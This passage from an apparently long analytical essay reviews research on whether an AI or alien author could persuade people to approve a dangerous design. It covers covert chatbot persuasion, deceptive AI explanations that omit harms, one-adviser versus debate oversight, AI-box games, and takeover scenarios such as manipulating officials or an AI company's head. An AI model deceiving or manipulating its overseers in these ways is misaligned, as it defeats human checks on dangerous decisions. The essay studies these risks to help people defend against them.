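The fading of a persuasive effect protects people only if it happens before they act. A government would need years to build the energy source, so enthusiasm might pass before construction began. A laboratory could make a molecule within days of reading about it. But supporters of a slow project could keep rereading the rationale and quoting it at meetings, whereas the people in these experiments had only a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

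### Persuasion in everyday use

In the best test so far, eight weeks of repeated contact with a chatbot had surprisingly little effect on people's political views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for the full period, and some of these then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against them.

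The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely their answers varied. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also converted these effects into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert version shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open one by 21. These points count people who would change their vote, so they are not comparable with points on the 0–100 scale.

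The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who used it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This limited exposure was only part of the reason it persuaded so little. Even allowing for the people it never reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, and people who saw more of the arguments were no more persuaded.

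Some researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. Their conclusion is less reassuring when an AI explains why its design should be built. Somebody who receives plans for an energy source will want to know why they should build it, and will read the explanation with full attention. Reading it is much closer to having an open conversation about the subject than to coming across a passing remark in a chat about holiday plans.

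People in the open conversation were far more likely than those who chatted about an unrelated topic to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway. Readers of a rationale will likewise know that its author wants the design built. This should make them more careful, but it may not stop them from being persuaded.

The result for covert persuasion is more relevant to an AI that helps people evaluate a design. An engineering team might discuss the design with such an AI every day. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media in some conversations and gave a balanced view in others. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was less than half that of the open conversation about basic income, but about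 five times that of the eight weeks of covert argument. An AI adviser with a preferred design might have more influence over the engineers than the main result suggests.

### From a survey answer to a dangerous device

None of these experiments asked experts to judge a technical design. The participants were mostly members of the public who spent a few minutes on each question, with no colleagues to consult and no duty to find errors. The physicists deciding whether to approve the energy source would have months and laboratories to check the design, and professional reputations to protect. The 2026 experiments give slight evidence that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the better-informed participants were still not experts, and these figures measure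 the AI's lead, not its total effect.

The questions also differed from whether the energy source leaks, which is a matter of fact that an expert can test. Whether a country should introduce a basic income, for example, depends partly on what people value, so a person who changes their mind about it has not necessarily made a mistake.

How much an average shift in belief changes a decision depends on where people start and how sure they must be. Suppose ten officials rate their support for building the device at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and each votes yes if their rating is above 50. Five of them are in favour. A rationale that raises every rating by 13 points, about the size of the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments, wins over only the official at 45. If all ten had started between 40 and 50, the same rationale would have changed every vote from no to yes. If the rules required every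 official to reach 90, the rationale would fail in both cases.

Using a committee does not remove the danger. Members' mistakes often cancel out when they have different causes, but if everyone reads the same misleading argument, they may all make the same mistake and then find their agreement reassuring.

Some differences suggest a rationale could have more influence than these experiments measured. Most people have heard arguments about taxes or immigration, but nobody has an opinion about a reaction no one on Earth has observed. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue. Unlike the experiments' participants, the physicists would also be reading about something that could bring great benefits, from an author that plainly knows more than they do.

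Higher stakes might make readers more careful, but researchers can't test this by persuading officials to approve a real dangerous device. They could come closer by giving qualified engineers several weeks to review simulated designs, some with hidden flaws, and paying them well for correct decisions. Half the engineers would get the drawings with explanations, and half would get only the drawings. Comparing how many flawed designs each group approved would directly measure the harm the explanations did, at least for designs that the experimenters understood.

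## Can readers tell a sound explanation from an unsound one?

Researchers have already run simpler versions of that experiment, in which some people see only an AI's conclusion and others also see its reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 for definitely false to 5 for definitely true. After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their answer. About half saw only this verdict, and the others also saw an explanation. Roughly half the verdicts were deceptive, meaning the AI called a true headline false or a false one true.

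Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This result is less secure because they had not planned the comparison and because an honest explanation has less room to change a rating that is already roughly right. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, lists an earlier paper whose title makes the weaker claim that deceptive systems are just as convincing as honest ones. Even that would be a problem for people who receive a rationale, because if they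 find deceptive explanations as convincing as honest ones, being convinced is no evidence that an explanation is honest (the likelihood ratio is 1).

Readers noticed some bad logic. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. One headline said that the news channel Newsmax planned to expand. The explanation called this true because Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but a channel with no plans to expand could have done both. In the 2024 version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines.

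A careful author can avoid this weakness. If the rationale for the energy source included the premise "These are all the ways in which the device could cause harm," the argument would be valid, and the physicists would find no flaw in its logic. That premise would be the only false one, and they cannot check it.

People who did well on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were not measurably harder to deceive. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though they may have been overconfident about what they knew.

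The researchers may have got one item wrong themselves. About half the participants judged trivia instead of headlines, which brings the full experiment to 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings. The 2024 version lists the trivia item "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and it labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it. Flight recorders are orange, so the error seems to have got past every author, though each had checked the facts independently. This item does not affect the results for headlines.

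GPT-3, an early language model, wrote all of these explanations, each only a sentence or two long. The researchers selected the best ones, so the experiment shows what GPT-3 could do with some human help. Later work raises the same concern. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) extends it from headlines to conspiracy theories, and in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants barely noticed when a much newer model's claims were inaccurate.

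### When explanations help

Honest explanations from ordinary AI systems do little to improve people's decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of experiments from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no advice, but only 0.09 better than people who received advice without an explanation. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the advice. In the most reliable studies, the difference made by explanations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of these explanations showed which inputs had influenced the AI, and few resembled a written argument.

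An average effect close to zero can hide two effects that cancel out. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) reports a test in which about 100 people per group answered logic questions from the American law school admission exam with advice from an AI. The AI was right 65% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers shortened a study guide's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and length. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, people who also saw the argument for that answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Overall, the arguments made no significant difference.

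*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar comparison, with an AI that combined several types of data. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overruled it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If everyone who didn't overrule the wrong advice followed it, then people who saw an explanation were about 1.2 times as likely to agree with the advice when it was right as when it was wrong (0.746 / 0.623). Someone who thought the advice had a 0.9 probability of being right should raise that only to 0.915 after learning that one such reader agreed with it.

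Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, even if the drawing doesn't reflect how the AI found the answer.

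Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In eight of them, people who had the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. In three of those eight, people also did so when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the explanation let people verify the answer.

One of those five was the maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this error, especially when they were easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh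 the effort of checking against its benefits, and that explanations didn't reduce the error in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

In some ways the physicists are well placed to check the derivation of the energy source. They could never have written it, but they can follow each line, much as someone can check a route drawn through a maze that was too hard for them to solve. A government would also give them a strong incentive to check it properly.

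The claim that the device is safe is different, because establishing it requires ruling out every way the device could do harm, including any that the rationale leaves out. Fok and Weld point out a similar problem with mazes, where one blocked route does not prove that there is no exit.

People may also need practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations tended to be useful when people were also told after each decision whether they had been right. An AI's developers could give reviewers this kind of practice, but the first recipients of an alien design would have no earlier results to learn from.

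### One adviser or two

Someone who receives a rationale for a design sees only one side of the argument. Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI systems call a similar arrangement consultancy. A single adviser defends an answer, right or wrong, and a judge who knows less decides whether to accept it. The alternative is debate, in which a second adviser argues for the other side, as in the experiments by Barnes and Christiano. In consultancy experiments, researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right 50% of the time.

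Khan and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of the language models that advised judges. When judges had a single adviser, they agreed more often with a stronger one and therefore became less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). But when two advisers debated, judges did better if the debaters were more persuasive, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

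The advisers in those experiments could read a text that the judges could not, so the judges depended on them for the facts, much as the physicists depend on the sender. An earlier study by Michael and colleagues (2023) used the same arrangement with human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of those judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

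A single adviser can also leave people more confident in a wrong answer. In the experiments in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

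The most recent human experiments resemble people reading about unfamiliar science. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and recruited 507 non-experts as judges. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played every adviser, and in debates each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges then chose between two statements, one true and one false.

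| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser made no significant difference, while the debate clearly improved judges' accuracy. However, the debate's judges started from a lower score, so they had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Voting helped more than small-group discussion, which left the accuracy of judges who had read a debate at about 62%. A committee considering a rationale might therefore do better to collect written votes before anyone speaks.

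These experiments measure how well judges distinguish right advice from wrong advice, not how often people would make mistakes in practice. If an honest adviser chose which answer to defend and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would also be right 90% of the time. But the judge would add nothing to that accuracy, and would agree just as readily with a hostile adviser.

Judges in consultancy can normally question the adviser, unlike readers of a static message, but the physicists would have far more expertise and time than those judges.

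Recipients might prefer to let another AI judge the rationale, but the AI judges in these experiments did not reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 84.4% of the time before it heard from a single adviser and 76.6% afterwards. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted copy gave in 25.8% of the time when it was right but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outvoted members gave in more often when they were wrong. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than all these judges, but they would probably also be judging a much stronger author.

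### Designs judged on paper

A written proposal can mislead expert reviewers even when nobody intends to deceive them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 experienced researchers ideas for new ways to prompt language models, and the researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Expert reviewers scored the written ideas from 1 to 10, and reviewers from a similar group scored the finished projects. Neither group knew whether a human or an AI had come up with each idea.

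| Source of ideas | Effectiveness, on paper | Effectiveness, after testing | Overall, on paper | Overall, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas lost 1.88 points for effectiveness after testing, compared with only 0.05 for the human ideas. Harsher reviewing in the second round can't explain this gap, since it would have affected both groups. The AI's ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. Scores before testing were generally a poor guide to scores afterward, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting in practice.

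The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they had only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting the result would be. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. When reviewers could see the experiments, they noticed unsuitable measurements, weak comparisons with existing methods, and high computing costs. They had almost entirely overlooked such problems in the proposals.

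Another AI idea had impressed reviewers because it included a plan for a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced a planned human study with an automatic judge for six of the AI's ideas, but Si and colleagues got the same overall result when they left these six out.

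People reading the rationale for the energy source could make the same mistake as these reviewers. They might assume the device works as described and spend their meetings on what cheap power would do for the country. They can also give a proposal credit for safeguards that nobody will fund later.

AI systems have become much better at research since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised methods for reducing bad behaviour in language models, and that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. That comparison was based on tests of the methods, so it does not show that reviewers have become better at judging an idea by reading about it.

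Experts may not agree on which of two proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues discarded judgements made without strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

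They then kept only pairs in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs in the final test, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the first 77% of the time. The best AI model in their August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, matched the first researcher 60% of the time.

Even the 77% figure measures agreement on cases that the researchers had selected for being clear. It doesn't measure whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues could have agreed perfectly and still have shared the assumption that the methods would work.

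The experts also worked quickly. Baig and colleagues gave them 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The physicists would take months, but the experts were judging short proposals in their own field, from an author that did not know far more about it than they did.

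### The feeling of understanding

Nobody can check everything, so readers need some way of deciding when to stop checking. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that when an explanation makes a subject seem clear, people often take this as a sign that they understand it and stop asking questions. This is usually a sensible shortcut, because real understanding tends to feel clear. But a hostile author can try to produce the feeling of clarity rather than understanding. A conspiracy theory, for example, can connect many puzzling events to one simple cause, and its believers may find the world easier to understand than before.

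A superior intelligence could probably produce this feeling very well. An honest one would have good reasons to try, because a clear explanation is also easier to check, so readers cannot treat clarity as a warning sign. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. On Nguyen's argument, one reason may be that readers finish the explanation feeling that they have already checked it.

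People are also poor judges of how much they understand. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, which Danry and colleagues describe as overestimating how well one understands something complex on the basis of a superficial explanation. In the usual demonstration, people rate how well they understand an everyday object such as a zip, then try to write down exactly how it works. Many get stuck and lower their rating.

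Recipients could test themselves with the same exercise. Before voting on the energy source, each physicist could put the rationale away and write out how the reaction starts, what keeps it under control and what would happen if a particular part failed. Anyone who couldn't do this would know that they had been relying on the author's fluency. Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal the radiation leak, though, because the rationale leaves it out.

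## Would a far more intelligent author be impossible to resist?

The arguments in these experiments came from people and existing AI models. A superior intelligence might be so much more persuasive that its readers' care and expertise would make no difference.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. But an AI would not need to start out this good at manipulation, because if it were good enough at AI research, it could improve its own social skills. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already warned in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an AI that could only answer questions might still manipulate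 the people asking them.

### Strategies that readers cannot foresee

Yudkowsky (2015) gives a more detailed argument in *Cognitive uncontainability*. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play at least as well as the program, so people cannot predict the moves of a program that regularly beats them. They do know that it will not knock over the board. A superior intelligence acting in the real world would have far more options, including some that people had never thought of.

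It might also know facts that people don't. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would see the point of running river water over warm surfaces, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution because they don't know the physics behind it.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky moves the example to the thirteenth century and draws two conclusions. First, if an AI's plan is valuable because it uses knowledge people lack, they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. Second, a superintelligence might influence people by a method they could observe without understanding why it worked, because people understand their own brains poorly and brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, mania and psychosis.

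The air conditioner is a weaker example if it comes with an explanation. In the earlier version, Yudkowsky specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. An explanation could teach medieval readers that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, and they could confirm this by standing in the wind in wet clothes.

But their understanding of how the machine cools a room would tell them little about its side effects. Around 1930, manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants because they do not burn and are much less toxic than the alternatives. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An honest rationale from 1930 would have explained the cooling correctly but omitted the damage to the ozone layer, much as the rationale for the energy source omits the leak.

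Still, people can refuse to build a machine whose behavior they cannot predict. Yudkowsky's first conclusion shows that building it would be a gamble. He needs his second conclusion to show that people would be unable to refuse, and that one has much less evidence. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post that argues for limits, notes that hypnosis seems to require suggestible people in a suitable setting, and that some of them may just be playing along. Hypnotists also cannot make people do certain things, such as harm themselves.

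The post considers two better precedents for controlling a brain from outside. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and shine a light directly on the exposed brain. People who know the internal settings of an AI model can construct innocent-looking inputs that make it produce an output they choose. A brain might have similar weaknesses, but an author would have to find them without knowing the brain in such detail, then exploit them through words on a page.

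### How much an author could infer

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a superior mind could learn a lot about its readers from very little information. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a binary pattern. The first transmission lasts about seven weeks and contains 4.2 million bits, which form a single frame of video. Another frame arrives every ten years. From the first few frames, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has three dimensions of one kind and two of another.

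The senders are slower and less intelligent than the humans, whose universe is probably a simulation on one of the senders' computers. After watching the senders for millennia, the humans infer how they evolved and how they might think. Once the senders explain how to reply, the humans pretend to be stupid and talk their way onto the senders' internet. This takes the equivalent of about 30 minutes in the senders' time. Within three of the senders' days, the humans have nanomachines in the senders' world.

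Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts a limit on what anyone can infer from data, because one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Even within this limit, twenty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million equally likely ones.

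*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the blogger titotal, disputes the claim about the apple. Newton's theory of gravity predicts practically the same frames and is much simpler, so the frames provide little reason to prefer Einstein's. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. But an author who wants to persuade somebody has to know which theory of human psychology is right, not just have it on a list of candidates.

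The story is also a poor guide to what a single message could do. The humans see an enormous amount of video before they try to persuade anyone, and they succeed by holding a conversation. Three days for the senders are half a billion years for the humans, so the humans can think about each reply for as long as they like. An AI talking to much slower humans would have similar advantages, but the author of a radio message would have no conversation and perhaps no video.

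### Why most persuasion fails

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us believe. On his page about the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he writes that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. He attributes this to "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that guard against harmful beliefs while leaving people open to good evidence. He reasons that if listening to others had usually done people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

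History gives some reason to doubt that a far more intelligent author would be impossible to resist. According to *Levels of superpersuasion*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner expected advances in behavioural science to make it common for leaders to control whole populations as Hitler had. This did not happen, because the science proved too difficult. The post also argues that famously persuasive people owed much of their influence to their circumstances. Rasputin gained great influence over the Tsar and Tsarina partly because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Others at court were not persuaded, and some of his opponents murdered him.

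Rasputin is a worrying example, though, because for several years the people he had persuaded were the ones in power. A rationale for the energy source could likewise persuade a head of government desperate for cheap energy, even if it failed to persuade most of its readers.

Mercier's evolutionary argument is also weaker for a new kind of author, because vigilance developed among people dealing with other people, and the cues it relies on may be misleading elsewhere. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the training that makes conversational AI useful may also give it characteristics that get past these defences, even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, a person who can explain nuclear physics fluently has usually studied it for years, so listeners have some reason to trust them. A language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. This is a hypothesis, but *Large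 language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* provides direct evidence that vigilance sometimes fails against AI.

If Mercier is right that people are too hard to influence, honest authors would also struggle to persuade them. Readers might ignore a true warning or decline to build a harmless energy source.

### How much intelligence adds

In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better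 comparison.

The persuasion experiments are consistent with greater skill adding fairly little persuasive power. The AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write at their speed and length, and single messages from larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human was, counting the coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls extreme results towards the average, but a simpler analysis also found no human who was clearly better than the AI. In an expert reaction to earlier experiments, Science Media Centre España concludes that AI is a prolific persuader but not a "superhuman persuader" in a psychological sense.

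A defender of Bostrom could reply that these experiments cover a narrow range of ability. Someone who tested only chess players of similar strength would probably conclude that skill makes little difference to the result. The experiments also used familiar political questions and conversations of about 15 minutes. Even with existing models, 48% of participants who initially disagreed with the position they discussed supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

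The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. *Levels of superpersuasion* agrees, and attributes this to how little so few words can convey. A superb chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and an author limited to 500 words may be similarly handicapped. The analogy shows that there is a limit but not where it is, since a strong player can still beat a beginner despite a large handicap.

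The post ranks persuaders from those less effective than a good salesman up to one that could control every movement of a person's body. Its author would be surprised if any AI became more persuasive than a great charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each of a huge number of people.

An AI would not need to be anywhere near irresistible to get a dangerous design accepted. The post remarks that you can sell a car to someone who wants one, but it is almost impossible to sell one to someone who doesn't. Most governments already want cheap electricity. The post also points out that human persuaders often offer something in return, such as money or status, which an AI in a box cannot do by intelligence alone. But an AI that writes a design offers the design itself, and its rationale only has to convince people that the offer is real.

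*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligence would gain enormous power by persuading the head of one leading AI company to act on its behalf, because so many people use these companies' models to write software. The author does not think this would be very difficult, since some people in the industry already feel warmly toward AI or have shown interest in delegating decisions to it.

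### Readers who have decided to refuse

A careful reader may be impossible to persuade of some conclusions. No author can give a sound proof that 2 + 2 = 5, and anyone who can count will reject an unsound one. The safety of the energy source is different, because readers might not recognise an unsound argument about new physics. However, they can choose a decision rule that does not depend on recognising one.

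Yudkowsky observes that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The game is so small that greater intelligence does not help. A government could make its decision almost as simple by refusing to build anything until its own engineers had tested it, so that writing a better derivation would not bring the author any closer to approval.

But games take place in the real world, where a player can act outside the rules. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Similarly, an author who could not persuade the government to break its rule might persuade voters to elect a different government, or persuade officials that the situation was too urgent for tests. A firm rule therefore limits the author only if the people who can change it are also hard to persuade.

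In *Could a superintelligence out argue a doomer*, forum members discuss whether an AI could change the mind of someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. One suggests that it could use invalid but extremely convincing arguments, since intelligent people often accept false ones. Another suggests that an AI that had already taken over could point out that the expected disaster had not happened. This argument would be reasonable, but only because the AI had first changed the facts.

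A careful reader might also take a grave risk for a valid reason. Turchin considers a civilisation with a 1% chance of surviving on its own. If it runs an alien AI that is equally likely to save or destroy it, its chance of survival rises to 50%. An author could exploit this reasoning without seeming trustworthy, because it would only have to convince its readers that they were almost certainly doomed without its help.

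### Most readers, one reader or any reader

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would be irresistible may have different claims in mind. They might mean that it could persuade most readers, a particular reader who was prepared to refuse, or at least one reader out of many.

Suppose 1,000 independent groups receive a rationale, and each has a 0.5% chance of acting on it. On average, 995 of them will resist it, so the rationale fails as mass persuasion. But the probability that at least one group acts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

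| Groups that receive the rationale | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

This calculation depends heavily on the groups being independent. Suppose instead that nine rationales in ten persuade nobody, while the tenth has a 5% chance of persuading each group. The average chance per group is still 0.5%, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 groups acts falls to about 10%. Real groups would lie somewhere between these two cases, because they would read the same expert reviews and share many assumptions but differ in how much they wanted what the author was offering.

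If one laboratory can make a dangerous molecule, the author needs to persuade only the least cautious laboratory in the world, so Mercier's evidence about the public in general is little comfort. The same differences among laboratories protect people from a false warning, which would have to persuade every laboratory not to run an experiment. If each of 1,000 laboratories independently has a 0.5% chance of running it anyway, the chance that all of them obey is less than 1%.

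The AI-box games tested only whether an author could persuade a particular prepared reader, and sometimes the author did. No experiment shows that a superior intelligence would always succeed, but it might not need to if a reader who resisted could be outvoted or replaced.

### An alien author and an AI author

The arguments for irresistible persuasion are much weaker for an alien that has never observed humans. If a signal from Kepler-22 arrived today, its authors would have sent it about 600 years ago, in the 1420s. The most recent light from Earth to reach them by then would have left in the 820s. They might have detected oxygen in the atmosphere, but they could not have known anything about modern people or their languages. Regular television broadcasts began in the 1930s, so only authors within about 45 light years could have watched one and sent a response that has reached Earth by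 now.

Such an author could not exploit an illusion or a turn of phrase that works only on human brains. It could still use physics that humans don't know, so the air-conditioner argument fully applies. It could also appeal to wants and fears that most technological species might share.

Turchin suggests another trick that requires little knowledge of the reader. The senders could disguise the message as private correspondence between two other civilisations. People who thought they had intercepted it might be less suspicious, because they would not think anyone was trying to persuade them.

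An alien author gets no feedback from its readers, but natural selection among messages that get recipients to pass on copies could partly replace that feedback. Turchin estimates that if civilisations are typically 100 million light years apart and the first appeared about 5 billion years ago, there has been time for around 50 rounds of copying. Developers can adjust a language model far more times than that during training. Selection would also favour messages that work on typical civilisations, and humans might not be typical.

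An AI trained on human writing has the information the alien lacks. If it can hold a conversation, it can also get feedback, for example by asking a physicist which step seems doubtful and then rewriting that step. The arguments about exploiting human psychology are therefore strongest for such an AI, though nobody has shown that human brains have weaknesses as dramatic as Yudkowsky fears.

But the AI's developers can restrict it in ways nobody can restrict an alien. They can show its rationale to only one committee, limit the length of its answers, or prevent it from replying at all. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up an alien broadcast. So although the AI has the advantage in persuading a particular reader, the alien may have more chances to find a reckless one. An AI available to the public would have both advantages.

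An AI can also earn trust over time. *Levels of superpersuasion* observes that many people already seem to run their lives by the advice of the chatbot Claude, and that an AI with no special talent for persuasion could gain great authority by managing a company or a government very well. An alien could try something similar by putting a harmless, useful design at the start of its message, but an AI could supply useful designs for years. People might then approve the hundredth design because the first ninety-nine had worked, and barely read the rationale.

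## Can a design be checked without trusting its explanation?

People can check some claims completely without trusting whoever made them. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors nobody has found. If a hostile alien sent two numbers and said they were the factors, anyone with a computer could multiply them in a fraction of a second and see whether the result was RSA-2048. The check would work regardless of how clever the sender was or whether it meant harm.

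Formal proofs share this property. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes them as proofs checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the program can check the proof without understanding the subject. The dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments could hide one false step among many true ones. A proof checker would reject the false step because it can't be derived.

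### Questioning an all-powerful prover

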